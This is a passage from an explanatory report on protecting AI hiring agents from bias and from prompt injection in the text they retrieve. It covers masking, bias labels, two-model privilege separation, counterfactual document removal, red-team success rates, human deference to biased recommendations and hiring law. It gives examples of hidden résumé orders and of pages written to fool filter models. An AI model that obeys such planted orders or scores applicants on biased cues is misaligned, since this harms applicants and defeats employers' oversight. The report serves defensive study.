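| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while sex became clear only from several weaker clues together. Deleting languages would not necessarily hide ethnicity, however. The experiment removed languages last, so it never tested a résumé without languages but with its other lines. Those lines included mosque volunteering and classical Indian dance, which would give most readers a good idea of the applicant's background.

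The clues also affected decisions. In a test where only the stated languages differed, four models most often chose the version suggesting a Chinese applicant, although no job called for a particular language. Asking the models to explain their choices slightly increased the average gap between groups, though results varied by model. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so models would probably find it harder to infer an applicant's background from a real résumé.

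Masking all four lines brought Gemini's guesses close to chance, but such lines can contain evidence relevant to the job. A hospital with many Malay-speaking patients has good reason to check which nurses speak Malay, and membership in a robotics club may be relevant for an engineer. An employer could mask these lines by default and restore one only when the job description calls for that information. The rest of the file would remain visible, and earlier experiments found that colleges, job titles such as "actress" and different descriptions of the same work can also reveal race or sex. Editing the model's activations targets the inference itself, but most employers have no access to them.

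Masking can still work when a record contains few other clues, as it did with DeepSeek in the emergency-triage experiment. But a doctor needs a patient's age and sex to judge many symptoms, so a hospital that masked them would lose some accuracy.

### Labelling a passage and leaving it in

Labelling a passage as biased avoids losing evidence, because the passage stays in the context with a warning attached. *Bias-Aware Agent* (Singh and Ngu, 2025) gave a GPT-4o agent access to a separate bias classifier trained on news articles. The agent retrieved news, ran the classifier on it, and added an analysis of any bias to its answer. When the articles behind an answer were all biased or all unbiased, the classifier recognised 18 of 20 biased cases and wrongly flagged 4 of 14 unbiased ones.

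More than half of those cases were biased, which makes the tool look more reliable than it would be in most searches. If only 5% of the pages an agent retrieved were biased, the same error rates would mean that only about 14% of the warnings were correct, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. The researchers also acknowledge that any such classifier may have biases from its own training. If it labeled one community's newspapers as biased more often than another's, it would add a new inequality to the file.

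Singh and Ngu wrote their labels for a human reader and did not test whether a label changes a model's decision. The experiment on remarks stored in memory did test the effect of warnings on a model. They could roughly halve the drift when a large model wrote them, but helped little or not at all when a small model did. Even with a warning, the deciding model still has to discount the passage by the right amount, and it may fail to do so when it recognises a distraction.

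### False statements in plain sight

Suppose an applicant falsely writes, in ordinary black type, that she ran an intensive care ward for four years. The page and the extracted text match, so hireEZ's detectors find nothing. A relevance filter keeps the statement because it is highly relevant to a nursing post. Masking does not remove it because it reveals neither race nor sex. In the earlier experiment with LinkedIn profiles, a hidden invented job often raised the model's rating, and the model would interpret the words the same way if they were visible.

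Barach leaves visible false claims outside the scope of ResumeShield, treating them as a problem of truthfulness. Hong and colleagues likewise say that false medical claims need fact-checking, which EXCISE does not do. Better relevance filters could make matters worse by removing irrelevant text around a false claim, so that the claim makes up more of what the model reads.

People who write the text an agent retrieves can also tailor it to get past the filter. A hostile page will look more relevant if it repeats the applicant's name and job title. If the filter is a language model, the page can include instructions for the filter. Barach points to recent work arguing that such detectors are unreliable because they follow instructions too.

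Checking a claim requires a source that the person making it does not control. An agent can compare a licence number with the public register in seconds. Confirming that someone worked on a ward for four years usually requires a call to the hospital, and there may be no record against which to check a stranger's accusation on a blog.

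## Limiting what retrieved text can decide

A false claim in ordinary visible text can get past every filter, so an employer has to assume that some bad text will reach its agent. The employer can still limit what that text can change. The strictest method splits the work between two models so that the one making the decision never receives the applicant's words.

### One model reads and another decides

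Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, trace the idea of splitting an agent into two models to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A "privileged" model plans the work and uses the tools, but handles the text only through placeholders. For example, it can tell the software to send "summary 1" to a recruiter without seeing the summary. This works for forwarding messages, but the privileged model can't choose between applicants if it sees only placeholders for their details.

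*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* loosens the rule. The quarantined model may pass on numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these can contain an instruction. The designer also limits how many values can pass at once, because a long series of numbers could encode a sentence.

The researchers built three agents with and without this separation, and attacked each with one planted instruction.

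| Task | Attack success, one model | Attack success, separated | Tasks completed, one model | Tasks completed, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging a meeting by email | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the planted words cannot reach the model that acts. How much is lost depends on how well the necessary information fits into fixed fields. A meeting time fits easily, while a description of a software bug does not. Hiring is probably in between, because a form can record a nursing licence but not how well a nurse handled an emergency.

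### One résumé, field by field

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same approach to résumé screening. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example adopts it:

1. Before opening any résumé, the hospital writes a form. It asks for years of nursing experience, years in intensive care, whether the applicant reports a current licence, and the highest qualification from a fixed list.
2. A reading model receives one résumé and the form. It has no tools and no access to other applicants' files.
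3. Ordinary software checks that every answer is of the permitted kind and discards anything else.
4. A deciding model receives the completed form and the job description, and gives a score.

One applicant has two years' experience, none of it in intensive care. The table shows what could happen to different pieces of text in her résumé.

| Text in the résumé | What reaches the deciding model |
|---|---|
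| Hidden order to give her the top score | Nothing, because the form has no field for a score |
| Hidden order to reject everyone from another college | Nothing, and the reading model has no other files |
| Hidden order to report 20 years' experience | "20", if the reading model obeys |
| False claim of four years in intensive care | "4" |
| Membership of a college alumni network | Nothing |

The design therefore stops orders about the decision or rival applicants, but the reading model can still obey an order about how to fill in the form. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an applicant could get the same benefit by sending a more impressive résumé. A hidden order therefore gains an applicant no more than lying on the résumé would, but the design does not detect lies.

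Fields that ask for dates and licence numbers are safer than fields that ask for a rating, because they leave the reading model less to judge. If the form included "overall suitability, 0 to 10", a hidden instruction to give a 10 would produce a number the form accepts. The shopping agent did use such a field, for how strongly each review supported a product, but it took the median over all the reviews, so one dishonest review had little effect. A résumé is usually a single document, so there are no others to offset a dishonest one. Factual fields may also leave the model less room to treat applicants differently because of their names.

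Some distractions can still affect the deciding model despite the separation. A completed form resembles the two-number descriptions in the decoy experiment, so the model should still score each form separately. A fixed formula could also replace the deciding model.

A cheaper alternative is to keep one model, put the résumé between special markers, and tell the model that everything between them is data. Barach reports that these markers stopped every attack in ResumeShield's tests, while filters without markers let 16.7% through. But the tests used the simulated screener described earlier, which was built to ignore instructions between the markers, and Barach expects the markers to be only partly effective with a real model.

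### How dividing the work changes who advances

An employer that replaces one model with two may also shortlist different people, even without an attack. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) found this with a different division of labour, in which an agent representing the employer had the job posting and an agent representing the candidate had the résumé. The agents exchanged messages before a fixed rule decided who advanced. The researchers compared this setup with a single request to one model, using 600 pairs of constructed résumés and real postings.

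With GPT-5.5, the share of applications that advanced rose from 33.3% with a single request to 39.3% with two agents. The two agents added 42 borderline applications and rejected 6 strong ones that the single request had advanced. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share barely changed, from 34.0% to 35.5%, but 24 applications newly advanced and 15 no longer did.

A lower cut-off for the single request could not reproduce these results. Gao and Jiang adjusted the cut-off so that both methods advanced similar numbers of borderline applications, then counted those that each method advanced in all three runs. With GPT-5.5, the single request consistently advanced 43 and the two agents 36, but only 24 applications were on both lists.

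Some of the new selections were also unstable. Of 20 selections that only the two agents had consistently advanced, 11 passed all three new runs, compared with 34 of 36 that both methods had advanced.

The two methods differed in more than the number of agents. The single request averaged the employer's and candidate's scores, so a high score could make up for a low one, which the two-agent rule did not allow. The two agents also used a median of eight model calls per decision, and a preliminary check rejected résumés that listed too few of the required skills. The results therefore do not show that dividing the work caused the change, or which method chose better people. An employer still has good reason to run its old and new systems on the same applications and compare which people each selects, since comparing only the totals can miss most of the difference.

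### Recording where each fact came from

A form that says "four years in intensive care" does not reveal whether a hospital confirmed it or the applicant simply wrote it. The hospital can attach a source label to each field:

| Field | Value | Source | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current licence | Yes | Public register | Register entry matching the licence number |
| Years in intensive care | 4 | Résumé | Nobody yet |
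| Dismissed for misconduct | Unclear | Blog post | Nobody yet |

The software that fetches each document should write the label, because it can identify where the text came from. If the model reading the document wrote the label, an instruction planted in the text could make it label a false claim "public register". Some security systems already mark data as trusted or untrusted and use a separate monitor to control where the untrusted data can go.

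Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest having the model cite the passage behind each answer so that a person can check it. Checking takes time, and the citations may be unreliable. In discussing product reviews, they warn that citations can support the choice of one product without explaining why the others were rejected. Similarly, citations might not show a recruiter why an applicant was rejected, even if the applicant's form looks accurate.

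Labels help only if the employer has rules for using them. A sensible rule is that an unconfirmed accusation can't lower a score. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants have a record that should disqualify them. A web search finds 180 of those records, but also attaches someone else's record to 98 innocent applicants, so about 35% of the people it flags are innocent. Now suppose a second, independent check confirms 90% of the true findings and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 162 true findings and about 5 false ones. The innocent share falls to 3%, but the employer misses 18 more real records. This invented example shows why a second check is valuable when most applicants have done nothing wrong.

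The calculation fails if the second source copied the first, so the second source should be one that neither the accuser nor the first page could have influenced, such as a court record or a former employer. The applicant should also get a chance to reply, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires for reports from outside agencies.

False claims in an applicant's favour need checking too, but phoning every former employer is expensive, so most employers would check only the people they are about to hire. This keeps a dishonest applicant from getting the job, but it does not help an honest applicant who lost a shortlist place to the dishonest one, unless the employer goes back and fills that place.

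### Training models to resist planted orders

Models learn in training to rank instructions by source. In some methods, the training examples contain planted instructions, and the model learns to ignore them and complete the original task. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps generating new attacks for the model to train on.

Models have quickly become better at resisting instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests using GPT-Red, resistance to instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, computer use and tool use. With the model's safeguards on, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

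The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives lower rates for Anthropic's models. In a general test by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, none succeeded against Opus 5. The companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures are not a ranking of their models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the outside test.

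These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt by an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding tests without extra safeguards and in 2.09% with them. The attacker's skill matters even more. Against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A low success rate for human attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined automated attacker.

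At the rate found in hireEZ's data, 10,000 résumés would include about seven with a hidden order. If 8.5% of those orders worked, fewer than one applicant would benefit. That suggests hidden orders are a minor problem for an employer using one of the newest models. However, the Gray Swan attacks tried to trigger harmful actions such as stealing data or transferring money. A model that recognises an order to steal a password may be less likely to treat a request to be generous as an attack.

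A public trial also shows why assessments of people are harder to protect than secrets. Willison (2026) describes an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that held a secret and accepted emails from anyone. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had made it reveal the secret. It was instructed never to reveal passwords or run commands in response to anything in an email. A hospital cannot give its screening agent a similar rule, because the contents of a résumé are supposed to change the score.

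### Removing one document to see whether the decision flips

An employer can also test a decision after the agent has made it, by removing one document and running the case again. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this idea to protect agents that take actions. When an agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message, their software measures how much each part of the context supports that action:

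*influence of X = log P(action with everything) − log P(action without X)*

Here *P* is the probability that the model takes the action. The software also divides by the length of the action's text, so that long commands do not get larger figures. A smaller model does these calculations to save time. If one retrieved document has more influence than the user's request, another model removes suspicious instructions from that document. The software also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the document, because that reasoning may repeat the planted instructions. The agent then chooses an action again. Kim and colleagues report almost no successful attacks on two sets of agent tasks, with little loss of speed or usefulness.

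In a related approach, *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task would still justify each action if retrieved text could supply facts but not steer the agent. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes checking this by rerunning the agent with a version of the retrieved text that is less able to steer it.

Neither test carries over directly to hiring. A résumé should have a great deal of influence on the score, possibly more than the recruiter's request, so a rule that flags any influential document would flag honest résumés. An employer instead has to ask which documents changed the decision and whether they should have. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant in 60% of runs (the figures are invented):

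| Document removed | Rejected | Influence on rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Web page about her town | 57% | 0.05 |
| Reference from a former manager | 50% | 0.18 |
| Hostile blog post | 20% | 1.10 |

The blog post turns a likely interview into a likely rejection, so a recruiter should read it and decide whether it is true and relevant. If a lapsed licence had caused the same change, the rejection would be correct.

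The test can miss documents that repeat each other. If two pages make the same accusation and either would be enough for a rejection, removing one changes nothing and both appear harmless. The employer should also remove related pages together. The test also needs repeated runs. Testing ten documents with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs with everything included, takes 220 runs. At the price per request that Morla and colleagues paid, this would cost about 45 cents per applicant. An employer could test only rejections and close decisions.

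### People reviewing biased recommendations

*AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the law firm Mintz, calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard against manipulation and bias. Such review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the agent.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose. Participants first chose without recommendations, then worked through three more sets of résumés with simulated AI recommendations.

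The "moderate" recommendations favoured one group about as strongly as three real models had in a separate simulation, and in some trials the researchers switched the favoured group. The "severe" ones recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
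|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Hiring experience did not significantly affect the results.

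Because the four candidates were equally good, the experiment does not show how often people would accept a clearly bad recommendation. But biased tie-breaking still adds up to unequal treatment over many decisions, and reviewers who see only one shortlist at a time are unlikely to notice it.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing may have helped. The test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with status. The University of Washington reported that bias dropped by 13% among people who took it first, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Task order affected how choices differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The change also concerned stereotypes about which groups suit which jobs, so it is not direct evidence that people deferred less to the AI.

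Participants' opinions of the recommendations also made some difference. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as by favouring White men for high-paid jobs, but by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. People may be less likely to notice and resist a bias they do not expect. They may therefore miss the bias of the models in the careers-page experiment, which favoured Black and female applicants.

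An employer could ask reviewers to record their own choice before showing them the agent's, since people chose fairly evenly when they saw no recommendations. Wilson and colleagues did not test that order within a single decision. Reviewers should also check some of the applicants the agent rejected, because a person who reads only the shortlist can't reconsider anyone left off it.

### What the law requires in the EU and New York City

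The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It also classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under the version adopted in 2024, most of the duties below were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers and lenders need to check which date now applies.

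Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also protect it against inputs designed to make the model err, which would include a hidden instruction in a résumé. Employers and lenders that use the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it and must tell applicants that it is in use. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the problem Wilson and colleagues measured.

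The Act covers text that an agent fetches while working. Its definition of input data includes data that a system acquires directly, and whoever uses the system must ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. An employer clearly controls which notes its agent keeps. It has less control over what a web search returns, though it decides whether the agent may search and on which sites. It is therefore uncertain how far the duty extends to an open web search. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but the Act does not expressly entitle them to copies of the pages the system retrieved.

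New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion but not credit. It applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

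The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 50% of the most-selected group, the impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 covers the effect of retrieved text only indirectly. If the auditor uses records of real decisions, the ratios include any effect that web pages and stored notes had on those decisions, but the auditor doesn't have to measure that effect separately. If the auditor uses test résumés without the agent's usual searches, the audit misses that effect. The pages an agent finds can also change the day after the audit, while the published results may remain valid for a year.
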